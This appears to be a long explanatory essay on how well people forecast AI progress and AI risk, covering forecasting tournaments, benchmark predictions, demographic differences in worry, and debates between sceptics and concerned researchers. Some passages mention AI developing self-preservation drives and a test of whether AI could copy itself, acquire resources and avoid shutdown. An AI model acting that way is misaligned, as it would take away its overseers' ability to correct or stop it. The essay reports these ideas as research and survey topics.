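Four surprises are stronger evidence against the forecasts than one, since events with a 9% chance do sometimes happen. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because all four depended on the same advances in language models. But however closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four could not have been higher than that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

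Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. This is probably one reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

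The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat extending the current trend either.

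The organisers also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Neither superforecasters nor worried experts can therefore cite these results as proof that better forecasters share their level of concern. However, the test was weak and could have missed a real connection. It used only 38 questions, and participants could score well on many of them by expecting nothing to happen, so the scores are a rough measure of skill.

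*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, according to the paper, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

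The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a similar mistake in its fourth wave of questions, in November and December 2025. Panellists forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so AI reached the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

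The forecast error looks less dramatic when counted in problems. The set contained only 15, so each correct answer added almost seven percentage points. The forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

People who already expected rapid progress have done better. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. They were mostly early in their careers, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

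| Test | Best score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on most of these tests, and Cybench was the only large underestimate. But the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a score of about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those people turned out to be about 30 points too low, while those who answered afterwards were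 about 10 points too high, so the combined median fell between the two groups' forecasts, close to the actual result.

Respondents were worse at predicting AI's effects outside these tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and Epoch AI judges that it did. They had underestimated how much AI could help with biology, as had the experts who thought AI would not match a team of virologists until after 2030.

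The survey didn't settle whether people who expect advanced AI sooner or those who expect it later are better forecasters. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly higher on the research tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on the RE-Bench question, where he had expected faster progress. A few months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that AI agents were improving at coding faster than they had expected.

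### When the measure itself wears out

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the best model can complete about half the time. It was five hours in January, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

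It is hard to say how wrong Cotra's original forecast was. METR's 95% range for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test included few tasks that long. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's own figure of 40 hours for Mythos Preview suggests that Cotra was far too cautious, but METR could not confirm that figure with its tasks.

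METR published a new version in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that the models did worse on tasks needing judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

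The trend seems more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the estimates of human time could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

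A forecaster could predict METR's measure accurately and still misjudge what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on that measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. This gap suggests that forecasts of automated research should not rest on METR's tests alone. It isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since the companies' work is messier than those tests.

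### Dates that came too soon

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted human-level AI too early. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for it, and 15 of those dates had already passed. This doesn't prove that the typical prediction was too early, because only those with early dates could have failed by 2012.

About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever people made them. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. The failed predictions followed much the same pattern as the rest.

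Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they misread a column about how people reached their predictions as a column about who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ.

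Another suspicion was that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, called this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly listed people who predicted that humans would one day copy their minds into computers, and found that their dates matched their own seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, compared with the 17% expected by chance if the dates were spread evenly over sixty years.

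A second check also found almost no evidence for the Maes-Garreau law. If the law held, older people would expect AI sooner because they have fewer years left, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time. The law might still apply to mind copying, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

Armstrong and Sotala offered a better explanation for the poor record: experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had received that feedback about human-level AI. They also argued that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs a new idea. This may explain why forecasters can underestimate how fast test scores will rise yet expect whole technologies too early. Companies can often raise a score with more computing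 power and effort, but molecular assemblers, which didn't arrive by the predicted dates, depended on chemistry that nobody had worked out.

### A $400 bet on a biological disaster

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a bet about engineered pathogens on the website Long Bets. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In *All We Have Is Each Other*, Ostertag quotes the detailed terms, which used the highest count from three health authorities. Casualties were ideally to include people who needed hospital treatment, so the event did not have to kill a million people.

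The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to go to charity. Rees thought that biotechnology was giving individuals the means to kill on a mass scale, and that even one successful attack would be too many. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that pessimists get too much credit for seeming responsible.

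Covid-19 easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, recalls that when the bet came due in January 2021, most experts believed the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from the laboratory, reported in December 2024 that none of them had. Most had taken no position, and one no longer existed. Pinker therefore expected to win, even though he told Ridley that he now put the chance of a leak at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker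 (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed rule and a deadline, and that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

Whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory matters much more than the $400. If one person had given such a disaster a 50% chance by the deadline and another had given it 5%, a laboratory origin would favour the first forecast by a factor of ten, while an animal origin would favour the second by a factor of only 1.9. The origin may never be known, which would leave the most important test so far of forecasts about biological disasters without a result.

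### From three years to eighty

Short-range results are most useful for judging how soon a technology will arrive, and much less useful for judging whether people would misuse it or an accident would kill billions. When the tournament's organisers told participants to assume general AI by 2070, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI tests are a good reason to doubt their dates, but expecting AI later explains only a small part of why they worry less.

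Small errors also grow as forecasts extend further into the future. If one forecast has AI's time horizon doubling every four months and another has it doubling every seven, they differ by a factor of almost fifteen after three years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, gives some reason for optimism about long forecasts, noting that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable. But it also cites a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. That study is relevant because whether a dangerous technology leads to a catastrophe depends on politics at least as much as on engineering.

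The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, whereas if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it less than 1.1 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%).

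## Which groups give lower or later estimates?

AI researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expect advanced AI about eleven years sooner than other researchers, and they give a higher median estimate of extinction risk. Among the public, women tend to be more worried about AI than men. But surveys that compare groups of the public mostly measure worry or support, and someone who worries more doesn't necessarily think a disaster is more likely or will come sooner.

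### The white male effect

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) asked 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans to rate a range of hazards. White women rated the risks much higher than white men did, but non-white women and men gave similar ratings. White men gave lower ratings than the other three groups, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect.

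The gap came largely from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than other people. Averaging can hide a minority like this and make white men in general look slightly less worried. For example, if 30% of white men rate a hazard 1 out of 4, and the other 70% rate it 3, as everyone else does, the average for white men is 2.4.

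Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) found the effect again in *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk*. White men in their survey were also more trusting of the people who manage technology and less attached to equality. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings, which is evidence against a purely biological explanation, though 214 people is a small sample. Trust is a more promising explanation, but people may instead trust a technology's managers because they already believe the technology is safe.

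### Are women more worried about AI?

Men and women also differ on AI, at least in their general attitudes. Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes a January 2026 study that found women in the United States and Canada were more sceptical of AI than men. Women's attitudes to risk and their exposure to the technology's effects helped to explain the gap.

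PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes a study that measured attitudes to risk by asking 3,049 people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who take the guaranteed money do so because they dislike uncertainty, not because they misjudge the odds. Similarly, a man and a woman could both give AI a 5% chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

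The researchers also ran an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. They gave different participants different probabilities that this would be good for the company's workforce. Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University (2026) that women supported AI as much as men did when the effect on jobs was certain. This is better evidence about causes than an ordinary poll, because the researchers controlled the uncertainty. Magistro also suggested that women are warier because science and technology have long excluded them, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment was also about jobs, and people may reason differently about extinction.

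The gap between the sexes varies with the harm in question. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports the share of women among people who named various risks from AI:

| Concern about AI | People who named it | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|
| Less creativity | 1,496 | 57% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 56% |
| AI is a big risk to society | 232 | 54% |
| Job losses | 1,864 | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 51% |
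| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50% |
| Bias | 676 | 46% |

If half of those surveyed were women, the 54% in the third row would mean that women were 1.2 times as likely as men to call AI a big risk to society. But with only 232 people in that row, chance could easily move the figure by six percentage points in either direction. The results for terrorism and job losses are more reliable because more people named them. Women and men were about equally likely to name loss of human agency, the item closest to the fear that people will lose control of AI.

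Other studies are also mixed. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a national study in which American women were more concerned than men about the use of AI in decisions, particularly at work. But *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) found no significant difference between the sexes in how aware 139 students were of AI's risks. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.20 to 0.47, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in one direction or a slight one in the other. Field of study mattered more than sex, with computer science students more aware of the risks than students outside computing and data science.

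These comparisons are between all women and all men, so they test only half of the white male effect. If the pattern Flynn and colleagues found also applies to AI, the gender gap should be large among white people and small or absent among everyone else.

### Women who research AI

Grace and colleagues found that women among AI researchers generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than men did. These women gave lower estimates of disaster, the opposite of what we would expect from the white male effect.

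That finding is probably based on very few women. To check whether their respondents were typical, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about a random sample of 369 of them, and had to guess each person's sex. About one in ten researchers was a woman, so the comparison seems to have included fewer than 40 women. Women who publish at leading AI conferences are also an unusual group, so we can't infer much about women in general from their answers.

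### Where researchers studied

The regional difference is better established. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues analyse, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else.

These researchers also gave a higher median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The table shows this estimate for several groups, along with the median chance they gave to an "extremely good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, if HLMI is built:

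| Group of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Extremely good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 15% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 10% |
| Work in industry | 5% | 12.75% |
| Work in academia | 5% | 10% |
| Had thought a lot about the subject | 9% | 15% |
| Had thought little about it | 5% | 10% |

The groups that gave more probability to extinction also gave more to an extremely good outcome. Researchers who studied in Asia therefore differ from other researchers partly in expecting AI to have more extreme effects, good or bad, and are not simply more pessimistic. The women differ partly in expecting less extreme effects.

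The evidence for a gap between groups is weaker for extinction estimates than for dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst outcome was 5% in every regional group. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a median can move from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers.

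Earlier HLMI dates are unlikely to explain the higher extinction estimates. Most respondents estimated the risk of extinction without a cutoff date, so expecting HLMI in 2040 rather than 2051 should have made little difference to their estimates.

The region may not cause the earlier dates either. Suppose that robotics researchers expect HLMI in 2060 and language-model researchers expect it in 2040, wherever they studied. If 70% of the researchers from Asian universities worked on language models, compared with 30% of the others, their average dates would be 2046 and 2054. The averages would differ by eight years even though researchers in the same field agreed completely. Real researchers may also differ in age, employer or the kind of AI they use every day. Where researchers earned their first degree also doesn't show where they live now, since many move abroad after graduating.

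The gap has only a small effect on the survey's overall date. About 39% of those who estimated when HLMI would arrive had studied in Asia, but researchers in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. If we treat living in Asia and having studied there as the same thing, the true share should be about 46%. Correcting for this would make the date earlier by about 7% of 11 years, or less than ten months. AI Impacts notes that researchers in Asia replied less often and gave higher estimates, which counts against the common suspicion that the survey attracts people who are too worried.

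### Employers, seniority and prior thought

Working in industry made little difference to researchers' estimates. Those in companies and universities gave the same median estimate for extinction, and those in companies were only slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes. Particular employers could still influence estimates, because "industry" includes both companies trying to build superhuman AI and companies that use AI to sort parcels.

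Neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected HLMI, although each comparison involved fewer than 250 people. Seniority had a somewhat clearer connection with estimates of harm. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the share of each group who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
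|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. That is fair when seniority is measured by citations, but the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was more than six percentage points lower among those with at least 20 years in their field than among those with at least 5. The gap between researchers with at least 20 years and those with 5 to 19 must be wider, because the at-least-5 group includes the most experienced researchers. Long experience might make people more sceptical of dramatic forecasts, or recent entrants might have chosen AI because they expected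 it to change the world. One survey can't separate these explanations. Even among researchers with at least 20 years in their field, the share was nearly half.

Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, while those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about them gave 9%. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject presumably makes predictions more accurate, but that people may also think about it a lot because they are already worried.

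The same paper also reports a much larger gap, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. That would put the first group's median above 10%, but it is 5% in another table. Across the whole survey, only 38% of respondents gave these outcomes a chance of 10% or more.

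Interest in the subject can matter far more than any of these characteristics when people choose whether to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of people who attended an event about AI and extinction at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The wording and format of the question differed slightly, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys. But much of the gap probably arose because people who go to such an event are more worried than those who don't.

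### Countries, parties and ages

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of the public in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This fits Gallup's finding about the "Worried West".

Researchers who studied in Asia were more hopeful about good outcomes but still gave a higher median probability of extinction, so optimism in Asia doesn't show that people there think a catastrophe is less likely. Members of the public could also be both excited and afraid. National averages can mislead too, because people in different countries may use words such as "nervous" differently.

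YouGov found that fear of extinction from AI had grown among American liberals but not among conservatives, widening the gap between them within three years. Conservative white men similarly gave low risk ratings in 1994, but a fixed difference in personality would not explain such a quick change. Liberals and conservatives may have heard different things about AI, or come to associate it with different politicians and companies.

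There is much less evidence on age, education and income, especially for probabilities and dates. The near-zero correlation between age and predicted waiting time for human-level AI came from people who chose to publish predictions, so it may not apply to the public. The clearest difference in dates is still the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, where the public differed from the other two groups by seven to nine years on when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks.

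### Nanotechnology and engineered pathogens

For nanotechnology, researchers have studied religion more closely than most other characteristics. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2009) compared American and European surveys in *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology in Europe and the United States*. Americans were less likely than people in many European countries to call nanotechnology morally acceptable. Acceptance was lower in more religious countries, even after the researchers allowed for each country's scientific output and its pupils' performance in science.

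Comparing countries can't show that religion causes individuals to reject nanotechnology, because religious countries differ from secular ones in many other ways. Scheufele and colleagues also discuss evidence that less religious people who saw benefits in nanotechnology tended to support it, and that this link was weaker among more religious people. Religious people could therefore agree with others about what nanotechnology will do and still object to it.

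These findings don't show whether religious people give lower estimates of feasibility or later dates. Strong moral objections to molecular assemblers may come from people who expect them soon, since those who think they are impossible have little reason to object. The survey questions were also about nanotechnology in general, which includes stain-resistant fabrics as well as self-copying machines.

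The expert surveys on engineered pathogens are too small to compare many groups. Seven biorisk experts supplied the 2022 tournament's final estimates, so one or two people could create an apparent difference between the sexes or between regions. The 2025 study of AI and epidemics had 46 experts, so even an equal split between men and women would have left only 23 people in each group. Public polls are larger, but those about only "a pandemic" in general don't measure which groups fear an engineered one.

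## Do lower estimates come from knowing less or from different assumptions?

AI researchers who know little about the arguments for AI risk tend to worry less about it. But sceptical forecasters who spent two months studying those arguments, and could explain them well, barely changed their estimates. Knowing less may explain some low estimates, but the best-informed sceptics seem to start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes and what counts as good evidence.

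### What AI researchers know about the arguments

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated this kind of disagreement by surveying 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

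Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Only 33% knew as little about the broader problem of making AI pursue human values. But 41% knew as little about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in ordinary machine learning, so not knowing a technical term is common even within machine learning.

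The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought it would have no goals of its own, people could always switch it off, and others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. People familiar with AI safety concepts leaned towards the second view. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people) thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

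The clusters are tendencies, not separate camps. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

There is only thin evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The few safety researchers in the survey could have produced most of that correlation. They scored 1.7 points lower than academics on whether the risks are overstated, on a five-point scale. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, these two differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge made no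 difference among everyone else. Worry can also lead people to read about a subject. And people can understand an idea without knowing its name: half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, but far fewer knew the term for the argument.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random: an explanation of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions significantly. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

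### Four months of argument

The 2022 forecasting tournament gave superforecasters and experts much longer to learn from each other. Its organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments, but the two groups hardly changed each other's estimates in four months. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes this failure to converge as the tournament's "most puzzling scientific question".

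Karger and colleagues later argued that the result is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, rather than weighing all of it impartially, especially on questions so distant that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. This explanation is plausible, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The evidence also concerns only the worried side, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their estimates.

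Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said comment threads were a poor way to explore complicated disagreements, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of them anonymous. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

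### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute tested these objections in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people who were much more concerned. In the tournament, the sceptics, including nine superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group.

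The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read about AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could explain the other's main arguments much as the other side would have.

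The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The discussions did not account for all of the concerned group's small shift, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4.

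This is good evidence that the sceptics' low estimates did not come from ignorance of the arguments. It doesn't show that information rarely matters, because the organisers chose sceptics who had already been through the tournament and kept their estimates below 1%. That selection probably excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers then chose a few for an hour's work.

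For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The organisers then calculated how likely each participant would think a catastrophe was if the answer was no. A question is informative for one person if the answer is reasonably likely to change that person's estimate a lot. It reduces disagreement between two people if the answer would bring their estimates closer together, on average across the possible answers.

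The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, show how little even this question would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a "yes" about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

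0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48.) Nearly 95% of the disagreement would remain, and the small improvement would come from Yael worrying less if nothing happened, not from Blake worrying more if something did.

The expected change is small partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Several surprises together might also move people much further than one, but the organisers did not ask about combinations. People also don't always know what would change their minds. The concerned group had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some lowered them because of the policy response that spring.

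Each side was most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said such a change would not affect them at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

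### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never, and 2045 in the concerned group. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to still need people, and societies to choose not to use certain systems.

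At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in human wellbeing to very low levels.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
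| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of them within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

A longer deadline explains only part of the agreement, because the list of harms also grew. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Widening the list of harms cuts that ratio to about five, and also extending the deadline cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, though, the gap by 2100 is wider for severe harms than for existential catastrophe, and it narrows only over the longer period. The sceptics mainly doubt that AI will kill everyone this century, but they still think it could do enormous damage, and one of them called even a 1% risk high.

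### The same facts, different starting points

Many of the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions based on long chains of theory tend to fail. The concerned group was more willing to trust theory and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

They also disagreed about which outcome needs explaining. A sceptic might say that extinction requires four unlikely failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, which makes the risk about 0.8%. A worried person might say that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, which makes the risk about 27%. Both could know the same facts about AI and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than thirty, because they divided the future into steps differently.

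Seeing the same new evidence doesn't necessarily bring such people's estimates closer together. Suppose one person begins at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They should move to about 1% and 77%. The gap between their estimates has tripled, even though both took the evidence into account.

Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. Ten of the 22 said they would become more worried about a catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, which would be unprecedented, while eight said they would become less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

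### An evening at Harvard

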